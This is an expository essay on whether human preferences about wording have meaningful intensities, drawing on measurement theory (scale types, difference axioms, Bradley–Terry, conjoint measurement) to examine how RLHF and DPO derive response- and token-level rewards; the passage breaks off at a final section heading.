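# Do human preferences have meaningful intensities at the level of words and phrases?

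## What a preference intensity is, and where reward learning needs one

A preference intensity is how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The idea comes from economics and psychology. It now matters for language models too, because developers train them partly on people's judgments of text, and the training turns those judgments into numbers.

Suppose an editor is working on a medicine leaflet and has two wordings of one sentence. Wording A is "Take one tablet a day with food." Wording B is "One tablet should be ingested daily in conjunction with food." Further down, the leaflet could read "Store below 25°C" (C) or "Keep below 25°C" (D). Someone who knows a particular reader's taste might claim any of the following:

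- The reader prefers A to B.
- The reader's preference for A over B is stronger than the reader's preference for C over D.
- The reader's preference for A over B is twice as strong as the reader's preference for C over D.

Saying that a reader prefers A to B is different from saying that she prefers A to B more than she prefers C to D. People often confuse the two claims in everyday speech, but they need different evidence. An editor can test the first by offering the reader both A and B and seeing which she picks. Choices like this can't establish the second claim. If the reader picks A over B for a leaflet's first sentence and C over D for its second, either preference could be much stronger than the other.

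### Scales, and the technical sense of "meaningful"

The usual vocabulary for sorting such claims came out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years and ended about as divided as it began. The members were arguing over a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the real dispute was about the word "measurement", and that it becomes tractable once we recognize that there are different types of scale. A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers leave it fit for its purpose.

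| Scale | Changes that do no harm | Example | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | which is greater |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a positive | Celsius and Fahrenheit | order, and the ratio of one difference to another |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a positive | length, mass | all of that, and the ratio of one value to another |

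Measurement theorists then used these allowed changes to define "meaningful". In Suppes and Zinnes's *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every allowed transformation of its numbers. In one of their examples, today's maximum temperature is 110°F and yesterday's was 100°F, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, so the statement is not meaningful. The ratio between two temperature *differences* is the same on both scales, and in another of their examples it is 0.95.

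This sense of "meaningful" is narrower than the ordinary one and doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from Roberts, "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo", which is meaningful because it is false in pounds, kilograms and every other unit.

Three numbers are enough to show what is at stake for preferences. Give three wordings the scores 1, 5 and 8. The step from the worst wording to the middle one is 4 and the step from the middle one to the best is 3, so the lower step looks bigger. Now square the scores, which gives 1, 25 and 64. The order has not changed, but the steps are now 24 and 39, and the upper step looks bigger. If the scores carry order only, the squares are just as correct as the originals, and "the lower step is bigger" is meaningless in the technical sense. Had the scores been on an interval scale, squaring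 would have been off limits. Doubling them and adding ten would have been fine: the scores become 12, 20 and 26, the steps become 8 and 6, and their ratio is still four to three. (Squaring keeps order only among numbers that are not negative, as Suppes and Zinnes point out, but other order-preserving functions do the same damage below zero.)

In the leaflet example, "the reader prefers A to B" needs only an ordinal scale. An interval scale is enough to say that one preference is "twice as strong" as another, because that claim compares two differences, and an interval scale fixes their ratio. "A is twice as good as B" needs a ratio scale, because it presupposes a non-arbitrary zero point, whether or not any actual wording has a value of zero.

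Saying that one preference is stronger than another is a weaker claim than saying it is twice as strong, and the first can be true without the second. Suppes and Zinnes describe scales of this kind, which they call hyperordinal. On such a scale, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 can be replaced by 1, 2, 5 and 15 because every comparison of gaps comes out the same. But the gap between the top two numbers goes from exactly twice the gap between the middle two to more than three times. A reader could therefore rank their own preferences by strength consistently without there being any fact about how many times stronger one is than another.

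When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is equal to the step from 6 to 7, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* observes. Researchers average such ratings anyway. Stevens thought this was strictly improper, but he conceded that it often leads to fruitful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing it. Statisticians still disagree about whether a scale's type should restrict the calculations done on it, and *Measured Inference* describes the controversy as nearly 80 years old.

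### From comparisons to scores

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of it. It writes by choosing a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers want the results to be helpful and pleasant to read, and nobody can write down a formula for that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way round the problem:

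1. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and say which response is better.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and gives back a single score, so that the responses annotators chose tend to score above the ones they rejected.
3. Developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The case for starting from comparisons is that people find them easier than scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that a human evaluator cannot give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can reliably say that one response is better than another. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. The annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert,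 in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model, which discards the strength of each preference.

The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The model sets the probability that an annotator chooses A over B at

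P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, then d is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. The probability rises to about 0.88 when d is 2 and 0.95 when d is 3. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, since only the difference matters. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, making chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to the difference between two responses' scores.

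Annotators supply only an order, but the differences between the resulting scores have definite sizes, which come from how much the annotators disagree. If 73 annotators in 100 choose A, the formula puts the gap at 1; if 95 do, it puts the gap at about 3. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data, a learner can recover the sizes of reward differences from comparisons whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but only the order from comparisons with no errors.

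The result depends heavily on the precise form of the errors, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and on an unlimited supply of data, which real datasets do not come close to providing. A typical response appears in a single comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, so no one can observe a figure such as 73 per cent. The reward model has to estimate it by generalising from other texts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that even a perfectly known percentage can mislead. Nearly everyone will choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with it, and nearly everyone will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The percentages match, so the formula assigns the two improvements the same size. The conditions that would make a difference in preference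 measurable at all are a matter for measurement theory, but this example already shows that how often people choose an improvement can fail to reflect how much it matters to them.

### When order is enough and when it is not

Reward learning may never use the sizes of preferences. Sun and colleagues argue something close to this. They say a reward model is meant to identify good responses, and any order-preserving distortion of the true reward identifies the same ones. They are plainly right about the common case where a developer generates ten responses to a prompt and keeps the best, since squaring a set of positive scores doesn't change which response scores highest.

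Training a language model is different because it maximises *average* reward. Take the scores 1, 5 and 8 again, now for three responses to one prompt. One version of the model always writes the response that scores 5. Another writes the worst response half the time and the best one half the time, for an average of 4.5, so the steady version wins. With the squared scores, the steady version averages 25 and the erratic one 32.5, so the erratic version wins. A model that always writes the best response would win with either set of scores, but developers have to choose among the models they can reach. They also usually penalise the model for drifting far from where it started, which means weighing reward against drift.

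The same problem arises between prompts, where it is harder to avoid. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models and three prompts. Model B wins on two of the prompts, with improvements worth 0.2 each. Model A wins on the third, where it corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. Counting wins selects B, even though A's improvement is worth far more than B's two combined. They proved that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can guarantee selecting the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models. An ordinal method may still select the right model in a given case, but the comparisons don't contain the information needed to confirm that it has.

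Whitfill and Slocum tested whether training makes such trade-offs by following 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they began with. Although a higher loss on a prompt is not quite the same as a worse answer to it, the run clearly gained on some comparisons at the expense of others, and the data did not record which ones mattered more.

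### Smaller pieces: tokens and spans

So far, every score has applied to a whole response. Language models read and write text in much smaller pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A span is a stretch of words, such as a phrase or a sentence, that an annotator marks within a longer text.

Scores at this level are useful because they can help training target the words at fault. Suppose a 300-word response is excellent except for one wrong date. A single low score for the response doesn't show where the error is, so training lowers the probability of the 299 good words along with the bad one. If an annotator marks the date as a bad span, or if some method scores each token separately, training can target the error. Lambert lists token and span feedback among the alternatives to comparing whole responses, and describes the alternatives as richer in signal, harder to collect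 and not much used in practice.

Training methods can also produce token scores without anyone asking for them. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The score inside direct preference optimization is built from these logarithms, so it also splits into one number per token. This split follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that any person has a preference of that size about that word.

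In the leaflet, this would mean a number for "ingested" by itself, and such a number could fail in three ways. First, there may be no intensity to measure, because the reader would pick "take" over "ingested" but doesn't prefer it by any particular amount. Second, the intensity may exist but be hard to elicit, so that the same reader says "much better" on Monday and "slightly better" on Thursday, or gives a figure that depends on how the editor phrased the question. Third, the reader may have a definite preference about the sentence, and be able to report it, but the preference may not divide among the words. "Ingested" grates in a leaflet but suits a toxicology report, and if its value changes with context like that, the word has no single value to carry from one text to the next. Evidence about one of these problems can leave the other two unresolved.

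## Theory: when the size of a preference means something

The leaflet reader may prefer "take" to "ingested" without there being any fact about how much. For much of the twentieth century, economists treated this as the normal case. Vilfredo Pareto early in the century, and John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in the 1930s, showed that the order of people's preferences is enough to explain what they buy. Hicks wrote that the theory should start from that order and that "nothing more can be allowed". On this view, a statement such as "she prefers hot chocolate to coffee more than she prefers tea to herbal tea" had no place in economics, because it compares the strengths of two preferences as well as ranking the drinks.

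This position is called ordinalism. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, break it into three claims:

- Utility numbers only represent preferences.
- Preferences only rank options.
- Choices only reveal that ranking.

A person could have preferences of definite strength even if her choices revealed only their order. The economist Oskar Lange took roughly that view in 1934. Allen replied a year later that the strength of a preference does not show in choices, so only introspection or questioning could provide evidence of it.

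Pareto rejected intensities less firmly than his followers did. He thought a consumer could know whether one change of goods pleased him more than another, but he left such comparisons out of his theory because he found them too imprecise for science. The success of demand theory is a good reason to leave intensities out of an account of shopping, but only weak evidence that people lack them. A developer who trains a model to maximise average reward can't leave intensities out.

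Measurement theorists have worked out the conditions under which the size of a preference means something. A person can directly judge whether she prefers one wording to another by more than she prefers a third to a fourth. An observer can infer the size from how consistently she chooses one wording over another, or she can show it by how much risk or money she would trade for the wording she prefers.

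### Judging which difference is larger

Take several wordings of a single sentence and call them P, Q, R and so on. Write PQ ≽ RS for "the reader's preference for P over Q is at least as strong as her preference for R over S". If she actually likes Q better than P, then PQ counts as negative. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved that judgments of which gap is larger yield an interval scale if they fit together in the right way, but they ignored direction and counted PQ and QP as the same size. Suppes and Zinnes later gave conditions for gaps with a direction, which amount to this:

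1. The reader can compare any two differences, and her comparisons are transitive: if PQ ≽ RS and RS ≽ TU, then PQ ≽ TU.
2. If PQ ≽ RS, then PR ≽ QS.
3. If PQ ≽ RS, then SR ≽ QP. (Undoing the larger improvement is the larger loss.)
4. Any two wordings have a third exactly halfway between them.
5. If one gap is larger than another, some wording inside the larger gap marks off a part of it that still at least matches the smaller gap.
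6. However small a gap is, any larger gap divides into a finite number of equal steps that are no bigger than it.

Together with transitivity, condition 2 implies that adjacent differences add consistently. Suppose PQ ≽ ST and QR ≽ TU. By condition 2, PS ≽ QT and QT ≽ RU. Transitivity then gives PS ≽ RU, and applying condition 2 again gives PR ≽ SU. So if each of two adjacent steps is at least as large as its counterpart, their total must be at least as large as the total of the counterparts. Suppes and Winet had already made this rule an axiom for gaps without a direction. If a reader says that both steps are larger but their total is smaller, no set of numbers can reproduce those answers.

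Suppes and Winet got from the judgments to numbers by repeated halving. Give the worst wording 0 and the best wording 1. The wording halfway between them gets 0.5, the next midpoints get 0.25 and 0.75, and so on. To measure any other gap, count how many of these small steps fit inside it. For gaps with a direction, the result is a function u such that

PQ ≽ RS exactly when u(P) − u(Q) ≥ u(R) − u(S).

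Any other function that satisfies this has the form au + b, with a > 0, so only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (Köbberling, 2006) derives the earlier results of this kind from simpler and more general conditions.

Baccelli and Mongin caution that the numbers are unique only once someone has decided to represent strength by *subtracting* scores. If we replace every score u with e^u, the ratios of the new numbers rank the reader's preferences by strength in the same order as the old differences did. Her judgments give no reason to choose subtraction over division. "Twice as strong" still holds after this change if it means that one gap splits into two adjacent gaps that she judges equal, since that is a fact about her judgments.

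The demand for midpoints is hard to meet in language, because English may not contain a wording exactly halfway between "take" and "ingested". Suppes and Winet admitted that the six household appliances in their example were too few to satisfy the axioms, and expected only that a longer list would come closer. Dana Scott and Suppes proved that no simple finite list of axioms picks out all the finite sets of judgments that numbers can represent. Even when numbers can represent a finite set of judgments, they may not be unique up to the choice of unit and zero. Suppes and Zinnes suggest first building a standard set of evenly spaced items and then locating other items between them, as a chemist uses a set of standard weights.

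Allen objected that such judgments rest on introspection. Suppes and Winet saw "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection" in many areas of economics and statistics, but they also described a choice that would provide the same information. A housewife who has a toaster and a waxer may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and presumably she makes the trade that gains her more. An editor could offer the leaflet's reader a similar choice by showing her a draft that contains both the clumsy "ingested" sentence and "Keep below 25°C", and letting her fix only one of them.

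Baccelli and Mongin examine several proposals for getting preference intensity out of choices, and this kind of swap is the only one they accept as both a real choice and real evidence about strength. Suppes and Winet explained that the method requires the values of the two items to add, with neither affecting the other, because trading the toaster amounts to preferring the pair (waffle iron, waxer) to the pair (toaster, blender). Sentences in the same leaflet may not be independent in this way. Condition 2 also stops making sense across sentences, because the reader would have to compare a dosage instruction with a storage instruction. The adding rule still makes sense there, since each of its differences can stay inside one sentence. Suppes seems never to have run the experiment, since in 1965 he still knew of nobody who had tried to measure utility differences this way.

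### Inferring size from inconsistent choices

Researchers in reward learning seldom ask people to compare differences. They infer the size of a preference from how consistently people choose, an idea that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Thurstone supposed that the impression an option makes on a person varies each time she considers it, following a bell curve around an average, and that she picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. The further apart the two averages are, relative to the spread of the curves, the less often chance reverses her choice. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure, with logistic noise in place of normal noise.

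The shape of the noise determines how a percentage turns into a gap. Under logistic noise the gap is the logarithm of the odds, which is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when people choose the better option 75% of the time and ln 99 ≈ 4.60 when they choose it 99% of the time. Under normal noise the corresponding figures are 0.67 and 2.33. The units are arbitrary, so the fair comparison sets the 75% gap at 1 in both cases:

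| How often people choose the better option | Gap under logistic noise | Gap under normal noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The same choices therefore make one preference 4.2 times as strong as another or 3.4 times as strong, depending on an assumption about noise.

In principle the data can test the assumption. Suppose people choose P over Q 75% of the time and Q over R 75% of the time. Under logistic noise the odds multiply, 3 × 3 = 9, so they should choose P over R 90% of the time. Under normal noise the figure is about 91%. Telling these apart would take roughly 3,000 choices between P and R, even if the two 75% figures were known exactly. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice,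 so a good fit does little to show which column of the table is right.

A more cautious method uses only the *order* of the percentages. Let PQ ≽ RS mean that people choose P over Q at least as often as they choose R over S. Condition 2 then becomes a rule about observable rates, known as the quadruple condition. In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, given a rich enough set of options, choice rates that satisfy this rule determine an interval scale with no assumption about the shape of the noise. The difficulty is again getting a rich enough set of options, and each comparison must now also be repeated enough times to estimate a rate.

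Sometimes no set of scores fits people's preferences. Models of this family imply that if people choose P over Q at least half the time, and Q over R at least half the time, they choose P over R at least as often as they make either choice. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this fails when preferences are circular, as in rock–paper–scissors.

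Even with the right shape, choices don't reveal how *much* noise there is. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of choosing A over B as a logistic function of

(r(A) − r(B)) / q,

where q is the scale of the noise for a given prompt. Multiply the rewards and q by the same number and every probability stays as it was. If q were the same for all prompts, this would be harmless, because the unit of an interval scale is arbitrary anyway. But people may find some prompts much harder to judge than others. A 73% preference could reflect a gap of 1 with noise of 1 on one prompt and a gap of 5 with noise of 5 on another. The choices look identical, and a developer who weighs an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on the other will get the trade-off wrong by a factor of five. Khorasani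 and colleagues show that margins of known size can sometimes fix q, but a single comparison between two responses never can, and most prompts in their training data came with only one pair of responses.

Noise that varies from option to option is a bigger problem, because it distorts the spacing within a single set. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes with normal noise, three options have averages of 1, 2 and 5 and variances of 1, 2 and 3. People choose the second over the first about 72% of the time, the third over the second 91% of the time and the third over the first 98% of the time. Averages of 1, 2 and 6, with a different set of variances, produce exactly the same three rates. The upper gap is three times the lower one with the first set of averages and four times with the second.

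The statistician Leonard Savage raised a different objection in a letter to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and a plain bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a fancy bicycle, slightly favouring the fancy bicycle. But he takes the fancy bicycle over the plain one without hesitating. If he picks his slight favourite 52% of the time in each of the first two choices, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that he will do so only 54% of the time. Luce and Suppes published the objection in 1965 and conceded that they could not fully answer it.

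A likely explanation is that the two bicycles are easy to compare, since one is the other with extras, while a pony differs from a bicycle in almost every way. Many pairs of texts are like the two bicycles. A reader might struggle to choose between two quite different explanations of how to take a medicine, but immediately prefer either one to a copy of it with a misspelled word. People choose consistently when the choice is easy, and importance is only one of the things that make a choice easy, so the typo and the dangerous medical advice in Whitfill and Slocum's example can both lose every time.

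Baccelli and Mongin reject this approach to measuring strength of preference. They say theories of noisy choice are for people who have no settled order of preference or who make mistakes in acting on one, and it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ordering of strengths. Their argument doesn't seem to hold for a reader who has firm preferences but makes more mistakes when little is at stake, because her mistakes would carry information about strength. However, someone would first have to show that her mistakes depend on the stakes and not on how similar the two texts are, and choice rates alone can't show that.

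### Trading against risk or money

Another way to measure how much someone wants something is to see what she would risk to get it. Suppose the editor has a good, a middling and a bad wording of a sentence. The reader can take the middling one for certain, or enter a lottery that gives her the good one with probability p and the bad one otherwise. If she is indifferent between these options when p is 0.8, the middling wording scores 0.8 on a scale where the bad one is 0 and the good one is 1.

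John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there are utilities such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The utilities are unique up to unit and zero, provided that one sticks to averaging. They also seem to compare strengths of preference. If she prefers an even chance of W or Z to an even chance of Y or X, then

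½u(W) + ½u(Z) > ½u(Y) + ½u(X),

which rearranges to

u(W) − u(X) > u(Y) − u(Z).

Many economists read the second line as "she prefers W to X more than she prefers Y to Z". Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that rearranging an inequality can't give it a new meaning. The axioms are about lotteries and don't include strength of preference. A cautious reader might feel that the steps from bad to middling and from middling to good are equal, and still want an 80% chance of the good wording before she would gamble. Her score of 0.8 would then reflect both how much she likes the wordings and how much she dislikes risk, and we couldn't separate the two using her choices among lotteries.

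Baccelli and Mongin think the objection succeeds, and it is hard to see how it could fail. Bouyssou and Vansnick worked out the necessary and sufficient conditions for the utility from lotteries to coincide with a separate measure of preference differences in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*. So the two can coincide, but confirming that they do takes judgments about differences as well as choices among lotteries.

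The dispute may matter less for training language models than it did for economists. Given a prompt, a language model is a lottery over responses. Whitfill and Slocum treat it as one, and assume that the developer's preferences among models obey axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind. The developer then needs numbers whose averages rank lotteries correctly, even if those numbers partly reflect caution. They wouldn't measure how strongly any reader prefers one wording to another.

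Choices under risk also depend on probabilities, and people may not accept the stated ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) sets out axioms that let an experimenter measure subjective probability and utility separately. The method needs an event that the subject treats as an exact even chance, and finding one was harder than expected because subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails. With the psychologist Sidney Siegel, Davidson and Suppes instead used a die with the nonsense syllable ZEJ or ZOJ on each face. They derived utilities for sums of a few cents in some cases, but the results did not settle whether the theory was right.

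Money avoids the problem of probability. In Suppes and Winet's version, a man called Jones owns two goods and can pay to replace each with something he likes better. The difference in preference is larger for the replacement he would pay more for. This requires only that he pay more for bigger differences, not that his payments be proportional to them, because Suppes and Winet use the payments only to order the differences and then derive their numerical sizes from the axioms.

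Whitfill and Slocum make a stronger assumption about money than Suppes and Winet do. They treat an improvement worth $5 as equal to exactly five improvements worth $1 each. This holds if utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that every extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many she has already spent. Suppose a reader would pay 4 cents to get "take" in place of "ingested" and 1 cent to get "store" in place of "keep". Whitfill and Slocum would conclude that the first difference is four times as large as the second, whereas Suppes and Winet would conclude only that it is larger. Quasi-linearity is most plausible when the sums are small relative to what a person has to spend. Both approaches also require the value of money not to depend on which wording the reader gets.

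None of these methods makes one person's numbers comparable with another's. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit, and a richer reader may offer more money for an improvement than a poorer reader who cares about it more. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whose satisfaction was greater. Anyone who pools scores from several annotators has to choose a common unit, and the axioms don't determine which one.

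### Whether there is a quantity to measure

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that an attribute may or may not be a quantity, so researchers should test whether it is one before they assign numbers to it. Michell (1997) adapts a definition from the mathematician Otto Hölder, with five conditions that a continuous quantity must meet. One is that whenever two magnitudes differ, a third magnitude equals the difference. Lengths meet this condition. For example, a 5-metre rod is 2 metres longer than a 3-metre rod, and 2 metres is also a length. Preferences might not meet it, even if a reader can rank them by strength.

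A trained reward model is poor evidence that preferences have sizes, because a model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula would produce differences of definite size even if the annotators' preferences were only a ranking.

Some earlier sceptics went further than Michell's demand for a test. By the 1940s a number of physicists and philosophers had concluded that psychological measurement was impossible because the methods of physics did not carry over. For example, nobody can lay two preferences end to end like rods. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes grant that the classical models of physical measurement mostly don't suit psychology, but argue that other models could. Their best example is the axioms for differences, which don't require combining preferences physically. Suppes and Zinnes consider these axioms as good a basis for measurement as the axioms for length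 or weight. The axioms answer the claim of impossibility but don't meet Michell's demand for a test, though they give researchers something definite to check.

Suppes and Zinnes describe one such check. Take five wordings, V, W, X, Y and Z, in order of preference. Suppose a reader judges that W is halfway between V and X, that X is halfway between W and Y, and that Y is halfway between X and Z. If the gaps behave like quantities, she should also judge that X is halfway between V and Z. One wrong answer could be a slip, but if she kept putting the midpoint of V and Z somewhere other than X, her midpoints would not mark equal distances, even if she could easily rank the five wordings. Suppes and Zinnes complained in 1963 that psychologists who asked people for midpoints seldom ran this check.

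## Theory: whether a word or phrase has a value of its own

Phrases, unlike preferences, can be joined end to end like rods, but their values need not add up when they are joined. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, imagine a person who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets. If the values of garments added up, she would still prefer the trousers after three more pairs were added to each side, so she would choose six pairs of trousers over three pairs and three jackets. But a fairly rational person may well prefer the three outfits. Her preference between the two wardrobes can be firm, and can even have a definite strength, although a pair of trousers has no fixed value.

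Phrases may be like trousers, unless they satisfy separability, the condition that a fragment adds the same value whatever text surrounds it.

### When the parts of a text add up

The theory of additive conjoint measurement can be used to test for something close to separability. It gives conditions under which the parts of objects can be assigned numbers whose sums reproduce a person's ranking of the whole objects. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a more general one in 1964.

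Suppose a friend asks, "Can you send me the photos?" A reply has an opening and a body, and three openings crossed with three bodies make nine replies. Here is how one reader might rank them, with 9 for the best:

| | "I'll send them next month." | "I'll send them tomorrow." | "Here they are." |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Affirmative." | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| "Yes." | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| "Sure!" | 6 | 7 | 9 |

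The ranking is additive if each opening can be given a score f and each body a score g so that the reader prefers one reply to another exactly when the first has the higher f + g.

Additivity requires *independence*, which means that the openings rank in the same order for every body, and the bodies rank in the same order for every opening. The table meets this condition because "Sure!" beats "Yes." and "Yes." beats "Affirmative." in all three columns, and the values in each row rise from left to right.

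Additivity also requires *double cancellation*, and here the table fails:

1. "Affirmative. I'll send them tomorrow" (3) beats "Yes. I'll send them next month" (2). Improving the body from "next month" to "tomorrow" must therefore be worth more than improving the opening from "Affirmative." to "Yes."
2. "Yes. Here they are" (8) beats "Sure! I'll send them tomorrow" (7). Improving the body from "tomorrow" to "here they are" must be worth more than improving the opening from "Yes." to "Sure!"
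3. Adding the two steps, the whole improvement in the body must be worth more than the whole improvement in the opening. So "Affirmative. Here they are" should beat "Sure! I'll send them next month". The reader ranks them 5 and 6, the wrong way round.

No scores can reproduce this ranking, even though the reader always likes "Sure!" best. If she swaps the replies ranked 5 and 6, scores of 0, 2 and 6 for the openings and 0, 3 and 8 for the bodies work. Scores of 0, 2 and 10 for the openings and 0, 3 and 12 for the bodies also work. The step from "Yes." to "Sure!" is twice the step from "Affirmative." to "Yes." in the first set of scores and four times in the second, so nine replies are too few to determine the relative sizes of the steps.

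We can determine them by using a part of the text that varies finely, such as a delay. Suppose the body now promises the photos within some number of hours, and the reader is indifferent between "Sure!" with 24 hours and "Yes." with 20. She is also indifferent between "Sure!" with 20 hours and "Yes." with 15. Then cutting the delay from 24 hours to 20 and cutting it from 20 to 15 are equal steps, because each exactly makes up for replacing "Sure!" with "Yes." We can measure other openings in these steps. If "Sure!" with 24 hours matches "Affirmative." with 15, then "Sure!" beats "Affirmative." by two steps and "Yes." by one.

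Bouyssou and Pirlot call such a series of equal steps a standard sequence. If there are enough of these steps and no option is infinitely better than another, the scores form interval scales with a common unit and a separate arbitrary zero for each part. The reader has only compared whole replies, without being asked how strongly she prefers any of them. If phrases passed these tests, conjoint measurement would give them values that a sceptic about introspection could accept.

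A real text has more than two parts, so independence must hold for every group of parts as well as for each part alone. For example, a reader who prefers a warm greeting with a curt sign-off to a curt greeting with a warm sign-off must keep that preference whatever comes between them. Ten phrases form 1,022 groups that leave out at least one phrase, but Bouyssou and Pirlot note that not all of them need to be tested if the set of options is rich enough.

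A ranking that passes every test may still not give reward learning what it needs. Suppose a reply with a slow body is worth 1 with "Yes." and 2 with "Sure!", while a reply with a quick body is worth 3 with "Yes." and 6 with "Sure!". Replacing "Yes." with "Sure!" adds 1 when the body is slow and 3 when it is quick. The logarithms of the four scores are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, so on that scale the replacement adds 0.69 both times. *The Rasch Model* describes the question for conjoint measurement as whether some order-preserving rescaling of the total can remove the interaction between the parts.

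That rescaling is harmless if the total represents only the order of the reader's preferences. But if preferences between whole replies have definite strengths, and 1, 2, 3 and 6 represent them on an interval scale, then we can't take logarithms, and "Sure!" is worth three times as much in the quick reply. Similarly, Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that adding parts and multiplying them are interchangeable when the total is ordinal, but not when it must also reflect differences in preference. A developer who trains on average reward needs numbers that can be added without rescaling.

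### When context reverses the preference

Rescaling cannot help when context changes the order of preference. Suppose someone writes two replies, a casual message to a friend who has asked for help with a picnic and a letter to a friend whose father has died and who has asked them to come to the funeral.

| | "I'll bring a salad." | "I'll be there on Friday, and I am so sorry about your father." |
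| --- | --- | --- |
| "Sure!" | better | worse |
| "Of course." | worse | better |

If each opening had its own score f, the first column would require f("Sure!") to be greater than f("Of course."), and the second would require the opposite. Rescaling the totals can't remove this contradiction, because any order-preserving change leaves the same winner in each column. "Sure!" therefore has no value of its own across these two texts, not even an ordinal one, although the reader may have strong and stable preferences within each text.

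Such failures are easy to find elsewhere. Bouyssou and Pirlot observe that most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and that someone may prefer pizza to steak but not pizza two days running. They also report a common reply from decision analysts, that when independence fails, the cause is almost always a poor description of the options. On this view, an analyst who wants variety to count should list it as an attribute. For the picnic and the funeral, the attribute would be something like "suits the occasion", which might well have a steady value. This is reasonable advice for modelling preferences, but it no longer gives the phrase a value of its own. "Suits the occasion" describes a relation between "Sure!" and the rest of the letter, so its value can't be determined from the word alone.

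*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) also introduced datasets in which the preference for a given prompt reverses under an alternative context. Existing models generally did better with the extra context but sometimes did not make full use of it, and further training on the reversals helped greatly. Because the researchers constructed the reversals deliberately, the datasets show that models need to track context, but they don't show how often a phrase changes from better to worse in ordinary writing.

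A phrase's value can instead be defined relative to its context. The value of "Sure!" over "Of course." in the picnic message is then the message's score with "Sure!" minus its score with "Of course." This difference has a size if preferences between whole messages do. That may be enough for an editor working on a single leaflet, who only needs to know how much better "take" is than "ingested" in that sentence.

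The editor can no longer reuse the number or add it to others. Suppose a reader doesn't mind whether a text uses American or British spelling but dislikes a mixture. The reader scores "my favorite color" at 5, "my favourite colour" at 5, and either mixture at 3. Starting from the American version, changing either word alone lowers the score by 2, but changing both leaves it the same. If the editor changes "favorite" first, "favourite" gets a value of −2 and "colour" gets +2. If she changes "color" first, the values swap. The reader's preferences between the four texts are definite, but they are no basis for choosing one order over the other.

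Values that depend on context also take far more measuring. Describing 20 openings in 50 contexts takes 70 scores if the opening's value is simply added to the context's, and 1,000 if every combination has its own value.

### Why preferences between responses leave token rewards open

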